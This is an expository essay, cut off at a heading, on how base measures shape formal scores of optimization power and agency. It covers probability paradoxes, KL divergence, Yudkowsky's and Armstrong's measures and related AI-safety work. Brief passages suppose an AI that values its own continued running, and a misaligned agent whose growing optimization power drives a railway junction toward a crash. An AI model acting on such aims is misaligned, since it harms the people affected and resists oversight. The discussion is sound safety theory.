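# How the choice of base measure shapes formal measures of agency and power

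## What a base measure is and why these scores need one

Formal measures of agency and power are mathematical scores for how strongly a system steers the world, how closely its behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal, or how much it could bring about if it tried. Researchers apply them to things as different as simulated robots, language models and members of voting committees. Almost all of these scores work by comparison. A system scores highly for hitting a small target or keeping many options open, but whether a target is small or the options are many depends on how the possibilities are counted.

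A thermostat holds a room between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees Celsius. If the possible temperatures run from 0 to 40 and every degree gets equal weight, the target band has one fortieth of the total weight. But if temperatures are weighted by how often the room would be at each one with the heating off, and the room would spend an eighth of the year in the band anyway, the band has an eighth of the weight. The thermostat then looks much less impressive, although neither it nor the room has changed. The same problem arises when counting options. A driver at a junction has three options if each road counts separately, two if a pair of roads that soon rejoin count as one, and a huge number if taking a road at 50 km/h and taking it at 51 km/h count as different options.

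A score's *base measure* is the weighting over possibilities against which the score is computed. The driver's case depends on a further choice of which possibilities to treat as the same. Both choices are easy to overlook because they are usually left implicit in a word like "uniform" or "random". The mathematics behind them is old, and much of it comes from a long dispute in probability theory.

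### Measures, cells and labels

A measure gives every set of possibilities a size, never negative, such that two sets with nothing in common have a joint size equal to the sum of their separate sizes. Length, area, mass and plain headcount all qualify. A probability distribution is a measure whose total is one. In symbols, with $\Omega$ for the set of all possibilities:

$$P(A)\ge 0,\qquad P(\Omega)=1,\qquad P(A\cup B)=P(A)+P(B)\ \text{ if } A \text{ and } B \text{ do not overlap.}$$

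These rules let you compute new probabilities from old ones, but they leave the initial assignment open, apart from giving 1 to the whole and 0 to the empty set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) makes this point early on.

Any measure with a finite total becomes a probability distribution when divided by that total, and the base measure is then also called a reference or default distribution. This does not work for a measure with an infinite total, such as length along an endless line, where every bounded stretch has share zero. Rathmanner and Hutter note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that no distribution can give equal probability to every item on an infinite list, because equal positive shares would add up to infinity and shares of zero would add up to zero. So equal weighting cannot be the default distribution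 over all whole numbers or all computer programs.

*Coarse-graining* means grouping fine-grained possibilities into cells and treating everything within a cell as the same outcome. For example, the faces of a die can be grouped into two cells, odd and even. The probability of a cell is the sum over its members, $P(C)=\sum_{x\in C}p(x)$. *Reparameterization* gives each possibility its own new label, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit or describe a cube by its volume instead of its side length. A quantity is *invariant* if it stays the same when only the description changes.

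A continuous quantity such as temperature typically has zero probability of taking any single exact value, so one works with a density $p(x)$, the probability per unit of $x$. The area under the density over an interval gives the probability of that interval. The density's numerical value depends on the unit used for $x$. *Hamiltonian mechanics is conservation of information entropy* (2020) gives the example of a rod with a density of 1 kilogram per metre, which is 1000 kilograms per kilometre, although the mass of each piece is the same in either case.

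### The cube factory

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's adaptation of an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and nobody knows anything else about it. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot depends on which quantity we spread probability evenly over. Spreading it over side length gives 1/2. Cubes with sides of at most half a foot are also the cubes with faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so spreading it over face area gives 1/4. They are also the cubes with volumes of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so spreading it over volume gives 1/8.

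All three answers come from the principle of indifference, named by John Maynard Keynes, which tells you to give alternatives equal probability when you know of no reason to favour one over another. Other powers of the side give other answers. An even spread over the $k$-th power gives $2^{-k}$, so with a suitable positive $k$ you can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Joseph Bertrand's original puzzle of this kind, from the 1880s, is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference is consistent with every answer to this puzzle from 0 to 1.

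It is tempting to conclude that probabilities depend on the choice of variables. They don't have to. A change of variables neither adds nor removes information, as Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) put it in the course of fixing the conversion rule, so the probability in each small interval has to stay put: $p(x)\,dx = p'(y)\,dy$. Apply that to the cubes. Start with side length $\ell$ uniform on $[0,1]$, which is a density of 1, and switch to volume $v=\ell^3$. The converted density is

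$$p(v) = 1\cdot\frac{d\ell}{dv} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,v^{-2/3},$$

which piles up near zero, and the probability of a volume of at most 1/8 comes to

$$\int_0^{1/8}\tfrac{1}{3}\,v^{-2/3}\,dv = \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{1/3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The answer is again 1/2, as it should be. If we start with a uniform distribution over volume instead, the density over side length is $3\ell^2$, and the answer is 1/8 in both variables.

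The two measures are different but each is consistent, and "uniform" can refer to either, depending on which variable the speaker has in mind. The trouble comes from assuming uniformity again after changing variables. A length-uniform factory produces about 500 small cubes in a thousand and a volume-uniform one about 125, so anyone could find out which factory it is by measuring its cubes, but not from the word "cube" alone.

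Rathmanner and Hutter turn this into a test for any rule that assigns probabilities before any evidence is seen. A rule passes if applying it in the old variable and converting the result gives the same probabilities as applying it directly in the new variable. Indifference fails the test for continuous quantities but passes for a finite list, where a change of variables can only rename the entries.

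Finite lists also have this problem, because their items can be grouped in different ways. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine 1000 draws, with replacement, from an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportion. You could give equal probability to each possible number of black balls drawn, from 0 to 1000, or to each of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of colours. The chance of drawing between 450 and 550 black balls is about 10% under the first measure and about 99.9% under the second, because far more sequences have a near-even split than a lopsided one. The number of black balls is a coarse-graining of the sequence, since it groups together all sequences with the same number of black balls. Adding up the probabilities of the sequences in each group preserves the second measure, while giving every group the same weight replaces it with the first.

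In physics, experiments have distinguished between different choices of cells. If two particles count as distinct individuals, there are four equally likely ways to place them in two boxes, and both land in the left box with probability 1/4. If swapping them makes no new arrangement, there are three equally likely ways, and the probability is 1/3. If they also cannot share a box, there is only one way, and the probability is 0. These are toy versions of Maxwell-Boltzmann, Bose-Einstein and Fermi-Dirac statistics, respectively. Photons follow Bose-Einstein statistics and electrons follow Fermi-Dirac, but no known particles follow Maxwell-Boltzmann, which is arguably the most natural way to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nobody could have settled this a priori. The same lesson seems to apply to the cubes: sometimes facts about the world determine the base measure,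 so a choice of measure can be wrong. There are rules for choosing one without such facts, but the best known, E. T. Jaynes's appeal to symmetry, can yield each of Bertrand's three original answers, according to the derivations in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015).

### Entropy and KL divergence

Many scores of agency and power use the vocabulary of information theory, and the cube problem follows them there. The *entropy* of a distribution over separate cases is

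$$H(P) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. It measures how spread out the distribution is. A fair coin has 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a certainty has none. Renaming the cases changes nothing. Splitting them does: record whether the head on a fair coin points north or south when it comes up, with equal chances, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5.

For a continuous variable, an integral over the density replaces the sum, which creates a worse problem because the entropy then depends on the unit of measurement. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log_2 w$, so the sides of cubes from the length-uniform factory have an entropy of 0 bits in feet, 3.58 bits in inches and minus 1.58 bits in yards. *Information Theory and Point Processes* (2022) requires that a measure of information at least stay the same when metric units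 are converted to English ones, but this entropy changes even between English units.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon described continuous entropy as randomness "relative to an assumed standard, namely the coordinate system", with equal small volumes getting equal weight. That weighting is a base measure, though the entropy formula doesn't show it.

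The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, puts it in plain sight. For a distribution $P$ and a reference distribution $Q$,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

again with an integral for densities. It is the expected log ratio between the two, averaged according to $P$. It equals zero when the distributions coincide and is positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $P$ gives weight to something that $Q$ rules out.

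Let $P$ be the length-uniform factory and $Q$ the volume-uniform one. In terms of side length the densities are 1 and $3\ell^2$, and

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\int_0^1 \log_2\frac{1}{3\ell^2}\,d\ell \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

In terms of volume they are $\tfrac13 v^{-2/3}$ and 1, the integral looks quite different, and the answer is 1.30 bits again. The conversion factor $d\ell/dv$ multiplies both densities and cancels in the ratio. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, gives the general result: KL divergence keeps its value under every invertible change of variables. (It is not symmetric, though. Swap the two factories and you get 0.62 bits.)

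KL divergence can also measure how small a target is. If a machine at the end of the production line destroys every cube with a side longer than half a foot, the surviving cubes follow the factory's distribution restricted to the small ones. The divergence of this restricted distribution from the factory's is $\log_2(1/s)$, where $s$ is the share of the factory's cubes that are small. The machine scores 1 bit if the factory's distribution is uniform over side length and 3 bits if it is uniform over volume. Someone who doesn't know the factory's distribution and assumes a uniform one is choosing between these two scores, perhaps without noticing.

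The link to counting is quite general. Strimmer retraces Ludwig Boltzmann's argument from the 1870s that if $Q$ gives the true probabilities, the probability that $n$ independent draws have frequencies $P$ is roughly $2^{-nD(P\|Q)}$. For 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the formula gives about $2^{-53}$, and the exact value is about $2^{-56}$.

KL divergence still depends on the choice of base measure. It is invariant under a change of variable as long as $P$ and $Q$ are both transformed. But the divergence of the length-uniform factory from "the uniform distribution" is 0 bits in the length variable and 1.30 bits in the volume variable, because "the uniform distribution" refers to a different $Q$ in each variable.

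### Mutual information and what merging does

*Mutual information* says how much one variable tells you about another. It is a KL divergence too, between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if each kept its own frequencies but they were independent:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose a panel has four keys, each of which lights its own lamp. If someone presses the keys equally often, the mutual information between key and lamp is 2 bits. The reference here comes from the variables themselves, so nobody has to supply a $Q$ from outside. But the result still depends on how often each key is pressed. If the person presses only one key, the mutual information drops to zero, even though the wiring hasn't changed.

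Now suppose the only observer of the panel is a camera that can distinguish the two red lamps from the two blue ones but can't tell lamps of the same color apart. The key and the camera image then share 1 bit of mutual information. Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the general rule that renaming outcomes one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged and merging them can never increase it. The same holds for KL divergence, and both facts are called the *data-processing inequality*. If you run $P$ and $Q$ through the same process, whether it merges cases or adds noise, the divergence between the results can't exceed the divergence between $P$ and $Q$.

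A short proof in *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (2022) also accounts for the loss. When you merge cases into cells, the full divergence splits exactly into two parts:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = D(P_{\text{cells}}\,\|\,Q_{\text{cells}}) + \sum_C P(C)\,D(P_{\text{within }C}\,\|\,Q_{\text{within }C}).$$

The last term is never negative, and merging discards it. If we sort the cubes into two bins, one for sides up to half a foot and one for longer sides, the length-uniform factory puts half its cubes in each bin, while the volume-uniform factory puts 1/8 in the first and 7/8 in the second. The divergence falls from 1.30 bits to 0.60. The missing 0.70 bits is the average of the divergences within the bins, which are 1.30 bits for the small cubes and 0.11 for the large. If $P$ and $Q$ had the same distribution within each bin, sorting would not have reduced the divergence.

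When there are three or more outcomes, KL divergence is the only Bregman divergence, up to a constant factor, that obeys the inequality. Bregman divergences are a broad family that includes squared Euclidean distance. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (2025) reproduces the theorem that establishes this uniqueness.

The inequality holds only if both distributions are merged in the same way. Comparing the volume-uniform factory with a volume-uniform reference gives 0 bits. Suppose we then merge the factory's distribution into the two bins but, instead of merging the reference too, reset it to uniform over the bins. Comparing (1/8, 7/8) with (1/2, 1/2) now gives 0.46 bits. Resetting the reference makes it appear that discarding detail created a difference.

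### Policies, rewards and utilities

The remaining vocabulary comes from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *Markov decision process* models a world in which someone acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

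A *utility function* $u$ assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred of two gambles has the higher expected utility. Preferences among gambles determine $u$ only up to scale and zero point. Replacing $u$ with $au+b$, where $a$ is positive, changes every expected utility $E[u]$ to $aE[u]+b$ and leaves the rankings unchanged. For example, if you are indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and nothing, then the utility of tea is exactly halfway between the other two. The utilities of nothing, tea and coffee could be 0, 1 and 2 or 10, 15 and 20, and both sets represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. A score that changes when all the utilities are doubled therefore depends on something other than the preferences.

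Each of these objects can depend on a choice of base measure. Consider a door controller with three buttons, two of which open the door and do nothing else. A policy that presses buttons uniformly at random opens the door two-thirds of the time. If we count the two door-opening buttons as one action because they have the same effect, the uniformly random policy opens it half the time. The same problem arises when sampling a typical reward function. You might draw each state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, while a colleague draws the square of each reward uniformly and gets noticeably more high rewards. As in the cube factory example, the result depends on which quantity is treated as uniform.

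## Optimization power: counting the outcomes at least as good

Optimization power needs very little machinery, only a ranking of the possible outcomes and a base measure over them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed it in 2008 in an essay called *Optimization* and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. You take the outcome that a system brought about, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high in the system's own order of preference, and work out what share of the base measure this collection holds. A small share means that the system hit a small target. Writing $y \succeq x$ for "$y$ is at least as good as $x$" and $\mu$ for the base measure, the score of outcome $x$ is

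$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\mu(\{y : y \succeq x\})}{\mu(\Omega)}.$$

Every halving of the share adds one bit, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

Stuart Armstrong, who examined the definition in 2012, starts with eight equally likely states, $X_0$ to $X_7$, and a system that prefers higher numbers. If the system brings about $X_6$, it scores 2 bits, because only $X_6$ and $X_7$, a quarter of the states, are at least as good. $X_4$ scores 1 bit because half the states are at least as good, and $X_7$ scores 3. If a cube factory's owner wants small cubes and the machine makes one with a side of half a foot, the machine scores 1 bit when outcomes are measured by length and 3 bits when they are measured by volume.

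Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, so the score is enormous if the space contains every arrangement. The score is much lower if the space contains only working vehicles, and lower still if it contains only the few thousand ways of reassembling the parts of the air conditioner. If one in 4096 of those ways cools the car, the score is 12 bits. The number of bits therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of space.

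### What survives a change of base measure

Suppose two people agree about what a system wants and disagree about the base measure. They will get different bits, but they can't disagree about which of two outcomes scores higher. Let $a$ be at least as good as $b$. Preference orderings are transitive, so anything at least as good as $a$ is also at least as good as $b$. The set for $a$ therefore lies inside the set for $b$, and no measure gives a part more than the whole:

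$$a \succeq b \;\Rightarrow\; \{y : y \succeq a\} \subseteq \{y : y \succeq b\} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{OP}(a) \ge \mathrm{OP}(b).$$

The proof assumes only that $\mu$ has a finite total. Such a measure can't score $b$ above $a$, but it can make them tie by giving no weight to $b$ or to anything else that is at least as good as $b$ but worse than $a$. With an infinite total, every outcome can tie. If a system names a whole number, prefers larger ones, and all whole numbers get equal weight, only finitely many numbers are worse than the one it names, so every answer scores zero.

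Changing the base measure can change everything about the scores except their order. Armstrong's eight states can be given any scores $b_0$ to $b_7$, provided that the worst state gets 0 and the scores rise with rank. A base measure that produces these scores gives $X_7$ a weight of $2^{-b_7}$ and every other state $X_i$ a weight of $2^{-b_i}-2^{-b_{i+1}}$. The weights add up to 1, and the states from $X_i$ upwards have a joint weight of $2^{-b_i}$, so $X_i$ scores $b_i$ bits. From a score of 40 bits with no base measure specified, a reader can therefore infer only that the outcome wasn't the worst one possible.

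The argument also depends on using a single ordering. Suppose a second machine at the cube factory works for someone who wants large cubes, and it delivers one with a side of 0.8 feet. With length uniform, it scores 2.3 bits and beats the small-cube machine's 1 bit. With volume uniform, cubes at least that large make up 49% of the total, so its score drops to 1.0 bit while the small-cube machine's rises to 3. When neither target contains the other, as here, you can make either one the smaller by putting nearly all the weight on outcomes that belong only to the other. If one target lies inside the other, the system with the inner target scores at least as high under any base measure, even if the two systems have different preferences.

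Improvements over time behave similarly. Alex Altair, who has also tried to build a theory on Yudkowsky's score, measures the optimization between a start and a finish as the difference between their two scores. Changing the weights can't flip the sign of this difference, but it can make the size almost anything. With equal weights, the move from $X_0$ to $X_4$ and the move from $X_6$ to $X_7$ each count as 1 bit. If $X_7$ has a weight of 1/16 and $X_6$ has 3/16, with everything else as before, the move from $X_6$ to $X_7$ counts as 2 bits. Swapping those two weights reduces it to about 0.4 bits.

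### Uncertain outcomes

Most systems can't pick an outcome with certainty; they pick an action that leads to a distribution over outcomes. A natural extension is to average the score over the action's possible outcomes, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does in its review of such scores. In Armstrong's example, a coin toss between $X_4$ and $X_7$ then scores 2 bits, the same as getting $X_6$ for certain.

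Shifting weight between $X_6$ and $X_7$ as before changes whether the coin toss scores higher than the certain $X_6$, which still scores 2 bits. The coin toss averages 2.5 bits with 1/16 on $X_7$, but only 1.7 with 3/16. The gamble and the system's preferences are the same in both cases. Nested sets therefore keep the order of single outcomes fixed when the weights change, but not the order of averages.

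The average number of bits can also rank options differently from their expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) shows this with three equally weighted outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Base weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, from worst to best, would put the two options in the right order (1.32 bits against 0.87), but it would be strange to choose a base measure for that reason.

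According to Armstrong, the problem arises because a ranking omits the distances between utilities. If the utility of $X_7$ rises from 7 to ten trillion, a coin toss between $X_4$ and $X_7$ becomes vastly better than a certain $X_6$. If the utility of $X_6$ then rises to ten trillion minus one, $X_6$ is again better than the coin toss, this time vastly. $X_7$ scores 3 bits and $X_6$ scores 2 in every case.

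He also considers treating gambles themselves as outcomes, with a uniform measure over all mixtures of the eight states. Getting $X_7$ with certainty is then a single point better than every other mixture, so the share of outcomes at least as good is zero and its score is infinite. If you still average scores, a gamble that yields $X_0$ almost always and $X_7$ with a probability of one in $10^{1000}$ also gets an infinite score, although nearly every other mixture is better.

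Fixing this requires dropping the averaging. You can instead score a gamble by the share of gambles with at least as high an expected utility, and both of Yudkowsky's essays suggest doing something like this with plans. This puts all plans in one ranking, so the "at least as good" sets are nested again and changing the base measure doesn't change the ranking. But the method requires a utility function (the next section covers scores that use one) and a base measure over plans instead of outcomes. Plans are, if anything, harder to count. The door controller with two equivalent buttons already had this problem with a single press.

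### Adding outcomes that nobody wants

Imagine a system that prints a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. It prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are $10^{10}$ possible outputs and a plain count gives the system 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it gets 66 bits for doing the same thing. This is Armstrong's example, and he wrote it after a commenter complained that the score mostly tracks the size of the space. The commenter offered a pair of questions: what is the smallest prime between a million and a billion, and what is the smallest prime between a million and a trillion? The answer is 1,000,003 both times. Counting every number in the range as a possible answer, it is worth about 30 bits in the first case and 40 in the second. (If only primes count as possible answers, the scores are 25.6 and 35.1.)

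In an extreme example from a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the list of outcomes has one entry in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. If the first entry is preferred to all the others, a plain count makes anything at all a superb optimizer, because the laws do continue to hold and no other outcome on the list is as good.

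Both cases look less silly if the base measure reflects what would have happened anyway. The laws of physics would have held, so nobody gets any bits for upholding them. If a printer left alone produces every ten-digit number equally often, its controller gets 33 bits for making it print 0, but if it prints 0 whenever it is idle, the controller gets none. The printer's size then matters only if it changes what the printer does by default, which seems right.

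No base measure over outcomes, however, makes the score reflect how hard a task is. The earlier discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, which Armstrong started, compares addition with logic. Suppose a solver has to fill in 200 binary digits and only one answer is right. By a plain count, it scores 200 bits whether it finds the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total, or finds the one assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula with 200 variables. A schoolchild can do the first task on paper, but nobody knows an efficient general method for the second.

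I don't think Yudkowsky's definition was ever supposed to capture this.

 

Optimization power measures how small a target the system hit, regardless of the effort it took. For a measure of intelligence, *Optimization* suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used.

### Worlds with and without the system

Weighting outcomes by what would have happened anyway leads to what Armstrong considers the biggest problem with the definition. A complete description of the world includes the system itself. When he wrote that eight states were equally likely and that the system made $X_6$ happen, he meant equally likely if the system didn't exist. The world in which the system produced $X_6$ contains the system, so it isn't any of those eight. To compare them, someone has to choose a coarse-graining that treats $X_6$ with the system and $X_6$ without it as the same outcome, and does the same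 for $X_0$, even though the system would never have let $X_0$ happen.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, work out a coarse-graining for a different purpose, to penalize an AI for changing the world too much. They compare the world in which a signal switches the AI on with the world in which something blocks the signal. Without coarse-graining, every fully described world has probability zero in one of the two cases, depending on whether it contains the running AI. So they describe each world by the values of a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. They have to leave out variables too closely tied to the switch. The AI's own electricity consumption would immediately reveal whether it was on, while a whole county's consumption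 might vary enough to hide the difference.

For optimization power, the preference ordering can provide much of the coarse-graining. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* has an example in its comments of a robot that tidies a room which, without the robot, would be tidy with probability 1/2048. If the robot's preferences concern only the room, tidy worlds with a robot and tidy worlds without one rank equally, so the set of outcomes at least as good as the actual one includes both. That set has probability 1/2048 under the no-robot distribution, so the robot scores 11 bits without any further coarse-graining.

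But suppose the robot wants above all to be switched on. Then every world at least as good as the actual one contains a running robot. The no-robot distribution assigns these worlds zero probability, so the robot scores infinitely many bits just for existing. The score therefore works best for systems that are indifferent to their own existence, unlike an AI that values its own survival.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a single switch decides whether the world is saved, and you force it into the right position, the second law of thermodynamics requires you to put a bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps by radiating a photon. This is a net gain only because you care about the switch and not about the photon. If you cared about every physical detail, you would have nowhere to put the entropy without affecting something that matters to you.

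### Which default?

Even once the set of outcomes is fixed, "the default distribution" can mean several things. Yudkowsky says that in a finite space you could count the outcomes. Later in the same essay, he describes the score as how surprised you would be by the outcome if there were "no optimization processes around", which makes the base measure a set of beliefs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the distribution to represent beliefs about what happens if we don't act, or if we take some default action.

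The tidying robot gets a different score under each base measure. Counting the two states, tidy and untidy, gives it 1 bit. Using the beliefs of an observer who is nearly sure that an unattended room stays messy gives it 11 bits. Suppose that, unknown to this observer, a housemate tidies the room one evening in four. Without the robot, the room is tidy with probability 1/4, which gives the robot 2 bits. A literal reading of the phrase about no optimization processes would require removing the housemate as well.

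Reading the score as surprise gives it a clear statistical meaning. Whatever the base measure is, a process that only draws outcomes from it has a probability of at most $2^{-b}$ of scoring $b$ bits or more, because the outcomes that score that high make up one of the nested sets. For an outcome that scores $b$ bits, $2^{-b}$ is therefore a p-value. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raises the usual complaint about p-values, which is that to infer that an optimizer is present, you also need to know what optimizers tend to do. If you knew that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence *against* an optimizer, although the chance of doing so well without one is only 1 in 1024.

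Garrett Baker raises a more basic doubt in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The better you understand how a system works, the less its results surprise you, so it seems that learning about an optimizer should make it less of one. Altair replies that the score measures how surprised you would be if there were no optimizer, even when you know there is one. He adds that the score was never a definition of optimization, which he defines as a system's state moving up an ordering. The score measures the amount of optimization, just as length measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

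This answers Baker's doubt as first stated, though another commenter finds the analogy unconvincing because length seems to be a property of the object and surprise a property of the observer. The same commenter thinks working out the default distribution is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution that makes tacos rarer in deserts gives the right score, but only because someone has already built in how much harder it is to get one there, which is close to what the score was supposed to measure.

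For the robot, a decent answer that also comes up in that discussion is to run an experiment: record what happens in the messy room with the robot, then reset the room and record what happens without it. This replaces beliefs with observed frequencies. The experimenter still has to decide whether "without" means a room with no robot, a robot that is switched off, or a robot that moves at random. The experiment also can't be run on a system that the world can't do without even briefly.

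### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, thinks the no-optimizer hypothesis is hard to construct. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you are confident you'll get there. To measure your friend's optimization power, you might imagine random turns at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each and only one route works, getting to the airport scores about 16 bits.

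This baseline doesn't match your beliefs. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to reach the airport because you know your friend is trying to get there. Measured against those beliefs, the arrival scores close to zero. To get the 16 bits, you have to forget your friend's competence while remembering the roads, the car and everything else. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an agency detector, a way to identify the agent's boundary so that you know what to forget. If so, the score could only be used to check agents you have already found.

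*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes one such detector, which looks for systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Your friend passes this test because they would take a different route if a road were closed. But if you need a test like this before you can compute the score, you are detecting agents with the test rather than the score.

Altair responds that people seem able to forget an agent in this way quite easily, and that doing so is useful, for instance when they compare a competent friend with a typical person. He also offers an alternative that removes nothing. It treats the whole situation as one system that moves from state to state by fixed rules. One runs the system from many starting states, measures how far up the ordering each run climbs, and compares the run of interest with the average. If an optimizer is present in only a few of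 the runs, it has little effect on that average. A probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater, for example, gets no credit if nearly every starting point leads there.

This removes the need for an agency detector, but there are now two base measures, one over states to convert each climb into bits and one over starting points to take the average. Changing only the weights on starting points raises or lowers every run by the same amount, so it can't alter which of two runs did better, but changing the weights on states can, as with the climbs to $X_4$ and $X_7$. Altair accepts that a measure over trajectories is necessary. He thinks optimization only means something relative to some other expectation, and these examples suggest he is right.

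Work on AI safety often uses a baseline in which the agent does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) collects several versions. One, by Vanessa Kosoy, is for agents that can hand any decision to a human, and its baseline is an agent that always does so. But it is not always clear what doing nothing means, and *Low impact agency* (2023) finds shortcomings in the main intuitive choices of default world.

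### Asking for results that hold under every base measure

Another approach is to leave the base measure open and look for conclusions that don't depend on it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes an initial distribution $p$ over states, a value function $g$ and an amount of power $k$, and returns a new distribution. With zero power it returns $p$ unchanged. As $k$ grows, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where $g$ is highest. One such rule multiplies the initial probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

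They illustrate the danger with a railway junction that has four settings. Humans value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent in charge agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the multiplying rule with $k=10$ gives the crash a probability of 70%. If the crash instead starts at one in a thousand and the other settings share the rest equally, the same $k$ gives it 0.7%. At $k=100$, its probability is about 98% even from this cautious start. As $k$ goes to infinity, the probability of a crash approaches 1 for any starting distribution that doesn't rule it out.

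Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic only if it drives human value to its minimum in the limit for every initial distribution and every optimizer. This definition needs no base measure, but their model of training uses one, because it guarantees that the agent disagrees with humans on at most a certain share of states, counted uniformly. At the junction, the agent disagrees about one state in four, so a 20% limit would exclude it. If we also record whether a signal lamp is red or green in each of the three safe settings, the agent disagrees about only one state in seven, so it passes with the same values as before.

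## Optimization measures built from utility functions

A ranking shows which of two outcomes is better, but not by how much. Altair described what this leaves out in a 2012 post, *mathematical measures of optimization power*. Suppose two systems each bring about an outcome of utility 10, and in both cases only 1% of the base measure lies on outcomes at least as good. Both score 6.6 bits, even if the better outcomes had a utility of 11 for one system and a million for the other, which then missed nearly all the utility it could have gained. The scores would also be the same if the worse outcomes were mildly disappointing for one system and catastrophic for the other.

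*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that a ranking alone can't settle which of two agents does better when each produces a spread of outcomes. Bits of optimization power can provide the numbers for this comparison, but the base measure determines how they are spaced. In the earlier example with equal weights on utilities 0, 3 and 4, the middle outcome is three-quarters of the way from the worst to the best in utility, but only a little over a third of the way in bits. This is why the coin toss between the worst and best outcomes scored higher than the middle one.

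### Finding a unit

The natural remedy is to use the system's own utilities, but their scale and zero point are arbitrary, so the score must not depend on either. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) applies the same requirement to a later kind of score and extends it to multiplying the utilities by a negative number, so a goal and its exact opposite receive the same score.

Altair's own tentative formula fails the test. It divides the rate at which expected utility rises by the absolute value of the expected utility. A rise from 1 to 2 is a gain of 100%, but if you add 10 to every utility, it becomes a rise from 11 to 12, a gain of about 9%. Altair tried to defend treating the utility of having no resources as a natural zero. That choice of zero may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the preferences.

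Commenters on the post proposed a better measure. It takes an option's expected utility, subtracts the average over all the system's options, and divides by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from that average. Shifting or rescaling the utility function doesn't change the result, but the measure requires weights on the options. For the door controller with three buttons, if an open door has utility 1 and a closed door has utility 0, opening the door scores 0.71 when the two door-opening buttons count separately and 1 when they count as one.

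You can also set the scale by the best and worst outcomes. Cross and colleagues do this in a continuous version of their model, where every value function has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. On this scale, utilities of 0, 3 and 4 become 0, 0.75 and 1. The drawback is that one extreme outcome can change the rescaled utilities of the others. If you add an outcome with utility −996, even one that never happens, the original three become 0.996, 0.999 and 1.

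*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried a score with the same weakness. It measures every utility from the worst one, $u_{\min}$, and takes the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

$$-\log_2\frac{\sum_{y\succeq x}p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}.$$

With equal weights on outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits and the middle one 0. Adding an outcome with utility minus 1000 and probability zero raises these scores to 1.58 and 0.58, contrary to the essay's complaint that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. As the worst outcome gets worse, the differences among the others become negligible compared with their distance from it. The score therefore approaches ordinary optimization power, and the sizes of the utilities again stop mattering.

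### Utility as code length

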